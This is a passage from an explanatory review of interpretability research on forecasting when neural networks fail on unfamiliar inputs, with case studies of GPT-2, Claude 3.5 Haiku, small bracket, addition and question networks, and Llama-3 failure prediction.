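The intact model passes on information about both repetitions. Several heads, including one of the four suppression heads, divide their attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". Two other suppression heads still attend mainly to John, which helps explain why the model usually gets the answer right. When Nainani and colleagues searched again for the circuit behind each new kind of sentence, they found the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections. The only additions were connections from the repeated "Mary", 10 for sentences that mention her twice and 20 for those that mention her three times. With these included, the isolated circuit's logit differences dropped to 1.62 and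 0.97, somewhat below the whole model's.

Researchers only partly understand how the model resolves the conflict. Both the model and the circuit do better when Mary is named first. An early-layer head tends to attend to whichever name appeared first, and the researchers suspect it helps determine which name the later heads suppress.

The two papers are easy to reconcile. Both found that repeating Mary weakens the model's preference for her name, but that the model still favors it most of the time (77% in one and 89% in the other, with different sentence templates). They differ mainly in what they count as the explanation. Reasoning from the heads correctly predicted the direction of the change. Applying the three-step summary literally would have overestimated the failures, and running the isolated circuit on the new sentences would have missed almost all of them.

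None of these could have given the size of the effect, which depends on how the suppression heads divide their attention between two repeated names, a case the original sentences never included. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that a circuit that gives the right answer where the model gives a wrong one has left out whatever determined the model's choice, and that circuits should be judged on the model's errors as well as its successes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tries to predict which individual sentences GPT-2 small will get wrong on the same task, which is harder still.

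### Knowing when a circuit will run

A forecast can also fail because the circuit doesn't activate when expected, or activates when it shouldn't. GPT-2 small has a circuit for completing phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) tested it on other wordings. When the prompt gives an end year and the model has to fill in the start year, the number should be lower, but the model still predicts a higher one. It does the same with years BC, which count down. The paper traced these errors to the same circuit.

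Someone who knew the circuit might have guessed that it would misfire on such similar wording, but would probably also have expected the model to complete "1732 is smaller than 17" correctly, because the circuit can solve that too. Instead, GPT-2 always repeated the 32. The study reports both results as observations and explains the first afterwards, so neither is a prediction. They do show that an account of a circuit needs to cover what activates it as well as the steps it performs.

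Explaining a known failure sometimes reveals others. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why long runs of a single word derail language models, and uses that explanation to identify other inputs that have the same effect without exact repetition.

### An addition network that looks back two columns

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, which makes carrying difficult because carries start at the right and can change the digits it has to write first.

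The network has three attention heads. For each answer digit, one head reads the digits in that column, the second reads the column to its right, and the third reads the column after that. Let sᵢ be the sum of the two digits in column i, counting from the units. The network's answer for column i is the last digit of sᵢ + cᵢ, where the carry cᵢ is 1 in two cases:

- sᵢ₋₁ is 10 or more
- sᵢ₋₁ is exactly 9 and sᵢ₋₂ is 10 or more

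Otherwise the carry is 0. The second case covers sums such as 45 + 55. The tens add up to 9, the units produce a carry that turns this into 10, and so a 1 passes on to the hundreds. But a carry can travel through any number of nines, and the network looks back only two columns. The sum 445 + 555 is enough to defeat the rule:

| Column | Digits | Column sum | Correct digit | Digit under the network's rule |
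|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 + 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 5 + 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

To find the thousands digit, the rule checks the hundreds and then the tens. Both add up to 9, so neither produces a carry on its own. The rule doesn't check the units, where the carry begins, so the answer comes out as 0 instead of 1,000.

Cases like this are rare among random sums, so the fault would barely lower accuracy on a test that used them. A column of two random digits has a 10% chance of summing to 9 and a 45% chance of summing to 10 or more, so the thousands digit depends on a carry through two columns that each sum to 9 in about one sum in 220.

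Quirke and Barez report that the network does well on simple cases like 45 + 55 but has high loss, the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, on cascades like 445 + 555. Ablation supports their account of how the heads divide the work. Ablating the head that adds a column's own digits raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez did not test their claim about how the last part of the network combines the three heads' results.

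This case is weaker evidence of forecasting than it first appears. In the introduction, Quirke and Barez say that analysis predicted the failure and experiment confirmed it, but in their detailed account they point out the failure in the training curves before they describe the algorithm. They give no error rate for cascading sums. The category that includes these sums has the lowest loss in their table of final losses, though they caution that figures at that level are not very informative. Cascading sums were also not strictly out of distribution, because the training data included extra examples of them. Someone who knew only that a small network had to write its answer from left to right could have guessed that long carries would be hard, but the mechanism implies a more precise limit, that a carry will pass through one nine but not two.

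A second network gives some independent support. It had a different random start and training method and a slightly different answer format, and it also handled simple carries but not cascading ones.

### Strings that mislead a character count

The most recent case concerns a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many documents in a language model's training data have lines of fixed width, and to continue them the model has to predict where each line breaks. It receives the text as a sequence of word pieces, not as an image, so it has to track line length some other way. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

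The model keeps a running count of the characters since the last line break and infers the line width from the distance between earlier line breaks. Certain attention heads compare the two numbers to estimate how much room is left, and later parts of the model compare that with the length of the next word. In the main example, the line held 42 of about 50 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten with its space and full stop. The model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Changing the internal count changed this prediction, which is good evidence that the model uses the count.

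The measurement depends on heads that attend from one line break to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues looked at the activity of these heads on a wider range of text. In records of changes to computer code, where "@@" marks the start of a section, the heads sometimes attended to "@@" instead of the previous line break. This suggested that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose, where it has no such function, could make the count wrong, because the heads might still treat it as a starting point.

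The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium passage without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to the "@@" as well as to the line break, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. The string had a similar effect when the model had to pick the shorter of two pieces of text. If the text after the "@@" was longer than the alternative, the model picked the alternative, as expected if it measured from the "@@" onwards.

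A control experiment inserted 180 two-character strings at the same points to test whether any unusual pair of characters would have the same effect. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and the break usually remained the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of those were related to code or to separating pieces of text. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the prediction more. This resembles the test that the invariance argument suggests, with attention as the internal quantity that indicates likely failure.

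Of the cases in this section, this one best supports reading the internals. Few people would have guessed "@@" from the model's ordinary behaviour, and the reason to expect it to work was specific to those heads. But the control was itself a behavioural search, and it found "@@" and other disruptive strings in 180 trials, which take little effort to run. Knowing the circuit saved some searching and explained the result, but it wasn't needed to find the string. The experiment also tried all 180 strings in the same passage, so it doesn't show how common the illusion is in other texts.

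### Which forecasts reach publication

These studies are a small and favourable sample. Li and colleagues cite the counting illusion as one of the few cases in which researchers used a causal analysis to propose a specific failure on unfamiliar inputs. It is hard to know how many similar attempts failed, because researchers have little incentive to report that they understood a circuit and designed an input to break it, but the network still worked correctly.

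Selection begins with the choice of task. Wang and colleagues chose the name task partly because it has an understandable algorithm. Gurnee and colleagues advise others to study behaviours that a model performs consistently well, since those are more likely to have clear mechanisms. This advice is sensible for making progress, but it means we can infer little from the success rate on published circuits about the messier behaviours that make up most of what a language model does.

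The choice of examples also matters. Suppose a network fails on 10% of odd-looking inputs for reasons nobody understands, and a team with a worthless explanation designs 20 such inputs. The chance that at least one breaks the network is 1 − 0.9²⁰, about 88%. If the team reports only the inputs that worked, its explanation will look confirmed. Mu and Andreas hand-picked their images, so their evidence is open to this doubt. The evidence from the name task is much less so, because Wang and colleagues measured an error rate over a whole class of sentences and compared it with a matched control.

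Some failed predictions have been published, but readers have to collect them from papers with other aims. Examples include the igloo that fooled one network and not others, and GPT-2's failure to use its greater-than circuit on a sentence that called for it. Gurnee and colleagues report first trying to understand line breaking with probes and interchange interventions alone. They made little progress, partly because they did not yet know to distinguish the width of the line from the number of characters already in it. If they had made a forecast at that stage, it would probably have been wrong, and they would have had little reason to publish it.

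## Predicting how each of many trained models will generalise

By studying many networks at once, researchers can count how often a forecast fails. They train networks that perform about equally well on familiar data but differ on shifted data. They measure an internal property of each network using only familiar inputs, then check whether it separates the networks that generalise well from those that don't. Every network is counted, so researchers can't report only the successes. If the networks are equally accurate on familiar data, that accuracy can't explain a correct forecast.

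### Counting brackets or nesting them

The 270 small transformers that Li and colleagues trained had to label strings of brackets as true or false. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols, and c(j) the number of closing ones. Two rules fit the training data:

- **Counting:** a string of length n is true if o(n) = c(n).
- **Nesting:** a string is true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before one has opened.

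The rules disagree about the string))((, which has three brackets of each kind in the wrong order.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ) | ( | ( |
| Opened so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Closed so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Violates nesting? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The totals match, so the counting rule gives "true". Positions 3 to 5 violate the nesting condition, so the nesting rule gives "false". In the training data, every true example satisfied both rules and every false one broke both, so no strings like this appeared. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training data.

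Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings where the rules disagree. Sixty-six networks labelled every string true, as pure counters would, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 28 networks, all with two or three layers, labelled at least 90% of the strings false. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training examples could move a network's score by more than 90 percentage points.

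Eighteen networks followed neither rule. They labelled a shifted string true if its first symbol was an opening bracket and false otherwise. They can't have relied on this for familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that this first-symbol rule is left over from early training, and that the rest of the network overrides it on familiar strings but not on shifted ones. All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights the task doesn't need. If they are right, the leftover rule is a real counterpart of the squared term in the two-number example.

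### Heads that track violations

A network that checks nesting probably has to represent where the violations are, and it might do so on familiar strings too. Li and colleagues looked for this representation in the attention from the end-of-string marker, where the network gives its answer. They count a head as tracking violations on a string if every violating position gets more attention than any other position, or if every violating position gets less. In the table's example, the violating positions are 3, 4 and 5.

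A head counts as hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. The two main types are violation-detecting heads, which always favour the violations, and sign-matching heads, which favour them only if the last symbol is a violation and otherwise favour the other positions. Among networks with any hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

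The forecast is that a network with a hierarchical head on familiar strings will follow the nesting rule on shifted ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labelled most of the shifted strings false, as forecast. The absence of such a head is less informative, since about a third of the networks that leaned towards nesting had no detectable hierarchical head. One-layer networks had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule.

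### Testing the forecast on networks held out

Li and colleagues also compared the head rule with two other predictors on networks held out from the fitting. One used summary statistics of attention defined without reference to nesting, such as the largest weight and the average position attended to. The other used only a network's depth, number of heads and weight decay. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5.

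| Predictor | Held-out networks chosen at random | Held-out networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other networks with the same settings were available for comparison, the settings predicted the rule better than the internals did. The random selection also included one-layer networks, which are easy to predict. When the combination of settings was new, the settings did little better than guessing, but the head rule, which uses the internals, still ranked 73% of pairs correctly.

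Generic statistics of the attention predicted slightly better than the head rule in both tests. However, they needed 150 or more networks with known results to learn from, whereas the idea behind the head rule comes from the definition of nesting. Running the network on a few shifted strings is simpler and works better than either method. The answers to strings such as )( would usually be enough to tell the three observed rules apart. Li and colleagues chose the task to show that such forecasts are possible, although nobody would need them for brackets.

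### Moving the right verb

Their second set of networks were 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes a question beginning with "Does". A model can form the question by moving either the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In all the training sentences, the first auxiliary was also the main clause's auxiliary, so both rules gave the same question. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives a question that starts with "Doesn't" and the second gives the correct "Does".

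All 79 models had the same design and training settings and differed essentially only in random seed, so the settings could not predict how their behaviour would differ. Li and colleagues looked in each model's first three layers for an attention head that, on at least 80% of familiar sentences, gave the main auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention just before the question began. They found one in 59 models, and 76% of those models usually chose the main auxiliary on the shifted sentences. Of all the models that usually did so, 85% had such a head.

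From those percentages, about 53 of the 79 models favoured the main auxiliary (45 of the 59 with the head and 8 of the 20 without it). Predicting this outcome for every model would therefore have been right 67% of the time. Finding the head raises the estimate for a given model only from 67% to 76%, while its absence is more informative, lowering the estimate to 40%. On held-out models, the head scored 0.76 on the ranking measure used for the bracket networks, slightly above the 0.72 of the generic statistics.

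The familiar sentences can't establish what this head detects, because the main auxiliary is always the first one in them, and a head that detected the first auxiliary would pass the same test. This may partly explain why the forecast is weaker than the one for brackets, where a head has to track the running count to qualify.

### Predictive heads that work against the rule

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make a network worse at following it. Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket networks to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. Performance on the nesting rule fell in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but rose in networks with sign-matching heads. Sign-matching heads are more common in networks that follow the nesting rule, even though they make those networks follow it less well.

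This reversal appears when Li and colleagues classify the heads by their behaviour on shifted strings. When they instead classify heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as the forecast does, disabling either type tends to reduce nesting. The two classifications differ partly because a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings consistently favour violations on shifted ones. The heads that suppress the rule therefore overlap with those used for the forecast but are not identical to them. Heads classified on shifted strings are also associated with the nesting rule, so a component can still be a good sign of a rule without helping to carry it out.

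In the question models, disabling the predictive heads changed accuracy on shifted sentences by less than one percentage point on average and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect. The heads predicted the rule in these models too, but the test found no evidence that they supported or suppressed it. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist and do not claim that they are common.

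Ablation on familiar data would have been a poor guide to any of this. Spreading attention evenly reduced the bracket networks' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the effects on familiar and shifted strings had a correlation of just 0.24. The correlation was low partly because the effects on familiar strings were nearly all tiny and so varied little. But these results would also be expected if, as Li and colleagues suggest, backup components compensate for the lost attention patterns on familiar strings but not on shifted ones. Disabling all the attention patterns together did not reveal the backups. They may lie elsewhere in the network, since a transformer can in principle check nesting with evenly spread attention.

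### Comparing whole circuits across styles of picture

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compare whole circuits instead of looking for one kind of head in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* They propose that a network is more likely to recognise dogs in a style it has never seen if it uses the same circuit to recognise them in photographs and in cartoons.

The researchers start with pretrained image networks, freeze the weights and add small trainable modules to a few of the later layers. After training these modules on several styles, or domains, they extract a circuit for each class in each domain. Each circuit is a graph of units joined by weighted connections. To find the units, they ablate one at a time and keep those with the largest effects on the score for the correct class. To find the connections, they ablate each of these units again and see which units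 in the next layer respond. They then use a graph kernel to score the similarity of two circuits from 0 to 1. Their preferred kernel counts small branching patterns that the graphs share.

Let Sᵢⱼ be the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in another. With c classes, the Circuit Alignment Score is

CAS = (1/c) Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − (1/(c(c−1))) Σ_{i≠j} Sᵢⱼ,

which is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Suppose a network has two classes, dog and guitar. Its dog circuits for photographs and cartoons have a similarity of 0.8, and its guitar circuits 0.7. The photograph dog circuit has a similarity of 0.3 to the cartoon guitar circuit, and the photograph guitar circuit 0.4 to the cartoon dog circuit. The score is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40. It falls if the network uses different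 routes for the same class, or similar routes for different classes.

The main test used 48 networks, one for each combination of four designs, four training objectives and three forms of regularisation (measures against overfitting). The images came from PACS, which has seven classes in four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). Each network was trained on three domains and tested on the fourth. Banerjee and colleagues calculated the score from pairs of the training domains, without using images from the fourth. Extracting the circuits requires labelled images from the training domains, although they describe the method as prediction from weights alone.

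The measure of success is rank correlation, which is 1 when ranking the networks by score gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the fourth domain, and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Three of the rival measures in the table, CKA, SVCCA and RSA, compare only activation patterns, not the connections that produce them. Office-Home has 65 classes of everyday object in four domains, and DomainNet has 345 classes in six.

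| Measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on new images from the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| RSA | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Ordinary accuracy is the strongest of these alternatives, and the circuit score outperforms it by 0.14 to 0.17. The practical advantage can be modest. When cartoons were the unseen domain, a developer testing networks in order of circuit score would have found the best one within five tries, compared with seven using ordinary accuracy.

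Circuit extraction is noisy, but probably not enough to explain the result. Banerjee and colleagues repeatedly extracted circuits from different samples of the same PACS domain and found an average dissimilarity of 0.096, compared with 0.501 between domains.

Banerjee and colleagues tested only one network per combination of settings, so any two networks differed in how they were built or trained. They therefore can't tell whether the score would separate two networks that differ only in their random seed. Networks trained in the standard way had low scores and low accuracy, while those trained with an objective meant to make them use the same cues in every domain had high values of both. The score still ranked networks well within a single training objective (0.89 to 0.96) and within a single design (0.91 to 0.95), so it reflects more than one of these choices. But Banerjee and colleagues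 did not compare it with a predictor that knows all the settings, which was the strongest baseline for the bracket networks.

It is also unclear which networks' accuracy the score predicted. The main text describes training on three domains and testing on the fourth, but a footnote attributes the true accuracies to the repository of DomainBed, a public benchmark. If those figures belong to other networks trained with similar methods, the study shows that the score can rank training methods, but is weaker evidence about individual networks. The significance tests used only ten random permutations, so their p-values can't be lower than about 0.09.

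### What the theorems establish

Banerjee and colleagues support the score with several theorems. One concerns the number of domains. Take two networks whose scores differ by m on average over all possible domains, with a standard deviation of σ from one domain to the next. If someone averages the scores over M randomly chosen domains, the probability of ranking the two networks the wrong way round is at most

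σ² / (M m²).

With three domains and σ equal to m, the limit is one in three. If σ is twice m, the limit is 4/3, which rules nothing out. The guarantee becomes strong only with many domains, but the benchmarks provide three or five for training. It also assumes that the domains are independent random draws, but the designers of PACS chose its four styles deliberately.

More importantly, this theorem is about ranking networks by their true average score. To connect this score to accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a network with higher accuracy on shifted data always has a higher average score. They don't prove this but check it on the same 48 networks that supply the main result, so the correlation of 0.88 is both the evidence for the assumption and the finding it is meant to explain. Since the correlation is below 1, the assumption can hold only approximately, as they acknowledge.

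They do prove that, in the limiting case where a network is perfectly accurate in every domain, its circuits for each class must share some structure across domains. The proof requires that, for each class and each pair of domains, some image could have come from either domain. This is plausible for two hospitals that use similar scanners, but less so for photographs and pencil sketches.

Another theorem shows that measures based on activations can't always distinguish a robust network from a fragile one, because two networks can produce the same activations on familiar data through different computations. It proves that such pairs exist, but not that training often produces them. Méloux and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their XOR networks. The ambiguity also complicates comparing circuits, since two graphs can look different and still compute the same function.

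### Predictors that need no circuits

An earlier result used the weights without identifying any components. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied language models fine-tuned on the same text classification tasks. They blended pairs of models with weights w₁ and w₂ into (1−α)w₁ + αw₂ and measured the error as α went from 0 to 1. For some pairs the error stayed low throughout, and for others it rose sharply in between. The models fell into clusters, and the error stayed low only when both models came from the same cluster. The clusters also generalised differently on specially designed test sentences. Models in one cluster behaved as though word order did not matter, and models in another relied on simple cues from sentence structure.

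The blending test uses only familiar data to identify clusters of models that are likely to generalise alike. Finding out which strategy each cluster follows requires testing at least one of its models on shifted data. The test would still be useful to a developer who has a hundred fine-tuned models and can examine only a few.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, argue against starting from mechanisms. They compare their markers to cholesterol, which helped doctors anticipate heart disease before anyone had worked out the biology. The markers describe the cloud of points that each class forms in the activations of a network's second-to-last layer. The two most notable are effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions of a cloud's spread that matter for telling classes apart, and a related quantity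 called utility.

In their theory, the number of random directions needed to keep P classes separable is

N = P·D / (Ψ(1 + R⁻²)),

where D is the effective dimension, R the radius of the clouds and Ψ the utility. A smaller D makes the familiar classes easier to separate. But across networks with nearly identical accuracy on familiar images, a smaller D went with worse performance on new classes. Chou and colleagues take this as a sign of overspecialisation, in which a network has discarded distinctions that the familiar classes don't require and new ones do.

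They then looked at 20 published network designs, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet, the familiar data. Where the older set had the higher dimension and utility, it also did better on the unfamiliar datasets, so choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have picked the worse set. However, the unfamiliar datasets contain entirely new classes, and the test trains a new classifier on the network's features. It therefore measures how useful those features are for another task, not whether the network's own answers remain correct.

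The advantage of a second circuit-based measure depends on which networks are compared. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, derive Dependency Depth Bias from the circuits of vision transformers and use it to choose among models before deployment. They report that it and a companion measure for use after deployment correlate with performance better than existing alternatives, by an average of 13.4% and 34.1% respectively. But in the supplement's separate results for 12 shifts between PACS domains, the best-known baseline, accuracy on familiar data, does nearly as well. Its rank correlation averages 0.88, compared with 0.90 for one version of the circuit measure, and it alone has the highest correlation on two of the shifts.

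Their collection included networks with no previous training, which averaged 48% on familiar PACS images, and others with extensive previous training, which averaged up to 97%. When networks differ this much, the better ones tend to be better on both familiar and unfamiliar images, so familiar accuracy is hard to improve on as a predictor. Internal measures can add more when all the networks have the same familiar accuracy, as in Li and colleagues' population.

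### From a population to one deployed model

A company that deploys a model usually has only one, or a few versions of it, and wants to know whether that model will fail. A rank correlation can show which of 48 networks is most likely to do best, but not whether that network will do well enough.

A result like the one for brackets comes closer, because it attaches a probability to a yes-or-no sign. If a new network comes from the same population, has two or three layers and contains a hierarchical head, the chance that it leans towards nesting is about 96%. But it is hard to tell whether a new network belongs to that population. A deployed model is often the first with its size, dataset or training method, so predicting its behaviour is more like the harder test on unseen settings. Even those settings were new combinations of values that Li and colleagues had already used in other networks.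 They also warn that individual attention heads may matter less in larger models. Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a frontier language model to find out which signs are reliable.

One alternative is to keep the model fixed and vary the data. The companion measure from Peng and colleagues, the Circuit Shift Score, compares a model's circuit on familiar data with its circuit on incoming data and treats a large difference as a warning. They tested it on one model per dataset, including a network for tissue slides that they tested on 34 sets of unfamiliar slides. In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison on PACS, the score reached a rank correlation of 0.98, higher than their own measure did. It doesn't need labels for the incoming data, but it does need the data itself, plus a set of artificially distorted images to set the warning threshold. It can therefore show that a model is probably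 failing on the inputs it now receives, but it can't be used before deployment to predict what will happen on inputs that nobody has collected.

### Whether a forecast needs the true cause

Li and colleagues conclude that an interpretation can be useful even if it is wrong about causes. They link this to instrumentalism, the view in the philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations and need not describe reality. They point out that geneticists can link red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers without knowing all the steps in between. Similarly, a hierarchical head can be a trace of learning the nesting rule.

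Banerjee and colleagues take the opposite view, that a predictor should measure the pathways that cause a network's answers. Li and colleagues themselves cite a study in which causal features predicted individual errors in language models better than non-causal ones did. A non-causal sign may also stop predicting a network's rule if whatever linked the two during training is absent in the next network. The head rule's drop from 0.85 to 0.73 on new settings is consistent with this, but that harder test also leaves out the easy one-layer networks, and no causal predictor was run on the same test.

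On this evidence, we can predict which rule a network will follow without a causally correct explanation, provided the network resembles others whose behaviour is already known. But such an explanation matters when changing the network. For example, a developer who noticed that sign-matching heads are correlated with nesting, and strengthened them to increase nesting, would probably reduce it.

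## Predicting which answers of a language model will be wrong

People who rely on a language model need to know which of its answers to distrust, and they can't learn that from its overall accuracy. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to identify wrong answers by checking whether the model had followed the same internal steps as when it answers such questions correctly. Most of their tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, on five tasks. They changed the prompts for each task in two ways, choosing changes that made the model less accurate.

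| Task | Changes to the prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a price falls within a range | New currency symbol; typos | 96% | 91%; 80% |
| Give the name that a sentence does not repeat | Chinese names; question reworded as a story | 98% | 83%; 71% |
| Name the country a city is in | Template in another language; unusual worked examples | 90% | 86%; 78% |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions (the MMLU benchmark) | New labels for the options; a distracting extra option | 65% | 60%; 55% |
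| Pretend not to recognise passages from Harry Potter | Longer passages; request reworded | 97% | 96%; 92% |

The second task is a version of the one that the GPT-2 name circuit performs. Because the training data of such models are often inaccessible, Huang and colleagues define a shift relative to the steps a task requires. For example, Llama may well have seen prices in pounds during training, but the currency symbol should not affect the comparison of numbers.

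### Locating an intermediate result

Huang and colleagues start with an account of how the model does the task, proposed in earlier research. For example, the model might be asked "Does the following item cost between $4 and $10? Item: $7." According to the account, the model checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and says yes if both are true. The outcome of each check is a causal variable, an intermediate result that the answer depends on.

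The next job is to find where the model stores each result. An activation holds information about many things at once, so swapping all of it between two inputs would carry over too much. Huang and colleagues used a technique called distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions within the activation and swaps only the part that lies along them. If r is the activation on a solved example, s the activation on another input, and Π the operation that keeps only the part along the chosen directions, the new activation is

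r − Πr + Πs.

For instance, if r is (3, 5), s is (8, 1) and the chosen direction is the first coordinate, the result is (8, 5).

Training adjusts the directions until the model's output after a swap matches the output the two-check account implies. It used 10,000 pairs of familiar examples that the model had answered correctly. In Llama, the result of the lower-limit check appeared around layers 8 to 10 and the result of the upper-limit check around layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-number part of the item's price.

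### Testing the result in solved examples

Once they have located the variable, Huang and colleagues use it to judge new answers. They call the main method counterfactual simulation:

1. Run the model on the new input and note its answer.
2. Work out what value the variable should have if the model reached that answer by its usual steps.
3. Copy the variable's actual value from the new input into an example the model has already solved, and see whether the output is what the account implies.
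4. Repeat with k solved examples. The score is the share of them that give the expected output.

Suppose the model is asked whether an item's price is between £4 and £10, and it correctly says "yes" for an item at £7 but wrongly says "yes" for one at £12. A "yes" implies that the lower-limit and upper-limit checks both came out true. A useful solved example is a range of $2 to $9 with an item at $15, where the upper-limit check is false and the answer is "no". Copying a "true" for that check into the example should change its answer to "yes".

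With the value from the £7 question, this might happen in 19 of 20 such examples, for a score of 0.95. In the £12 question, the unfamiliar symbol may have left the value somewhere between true and false. That value was enough to produce a "yes" there, but might do so in only 9 of the 20 solved examples, for a score of 0.45. The £12 answer therefore looks less trustworthy. The same procedure applies to the lower-limit check, using solved examples where that check is false.

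Averaging over solved examples matters because the rest of the prompt also influences the output. If V is the variable, B everything else in the activation and Y the output, the method estimates

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)],

which is how reliably V leads to Y when the background varies. This is the chain from X through V to Y that the invariance argument relies on, with a check on whether the link from V to Y still works for this particular V.

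A model can also be firmly wrong. If its upper-limit check for £12 wrongly gave a clear "true", every solved example would agree with the mistaken "yes" and the method would miss the error. Huang and colleagues also allow the expected value to come from the question instead of the model's answer, which would catch such errors. For prices and names, however, anyone who can work out the right value from the question already knows the right answer.

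Their second method, value probing, takes less compute. They train a linear classifier on familiar examples to read the variable's value, and use the classifier's certainty on a new input as the score. If the classifier gives "true" a probability of 0.98, the model's answer is probably right, but if it gives 0.55, the answer is more likely to be wrong. This is close to the invariance argument's test of whether V leaves its familiar range.

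### How well the scores separate right from wrong

Huang and colleagues measure success by AUC-ROC (AUC), the same ranking measure that Li and colleagues used for the bracket networks. Here it is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

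The two main kinds of earlier method used for comparison were the model's confidence and a linear probe. Confidence is the probability the model gives to the words of its answer. The probe is applied to the last token of the prompt and trained on familiar examples to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The table gives results for six of the ten shifts, using the best of four versions of the confidence score.

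| Shift | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, other language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Exam questions, distracting option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 shifts. Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84% over earlier baselines, which is consistent with a rise of about 0.14 in AUC over the earlier method with the best average (0.72). Choosing the best earlier method for each shift would have given an average of about 0.80, so much of the gain comes from not having to know which baseline to trust. This is still useful because a user without labelled examples of the shifted data can't know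 which baseline will work best.

Some of the leads over confidence are also small. For the reworded Harry Potter request and the cities in another language, the lead was within the variation between repeated runs. The result for the new currency symbol depended on how the researchers read the output. The AUC was 0.86 when they extracted the final yes or no, but 0.62, no better than confidence, when they compared the first words of the response.

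Counterfactual simulation is less useful on familiar inputs, where an ordinary probe did better on three of the five tasks, including prices (0.96 against 0.91). Its advantage appears when the model makes more mistakes. In one version of the city task, the prompt began with two worked examples from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and counterfactual simulation and the best confidence score both had an AUC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC of confidence fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

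Value probing averaged about 0.75 over the ten shifts, only slightly above the best earlier method. It scored 0.81 on the reworded name task but only 0.61 on Chinese names, where counterfactual simulation was almost perfect. A linear classifier's confidence often increases as inputs move away from its training data, so the classifier may give a high score to a value unlike any it was trained on. Counterfactual simulation inserts the value into solved examples to test whether the rest of the model can still use it.

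### Whether the causal location matters

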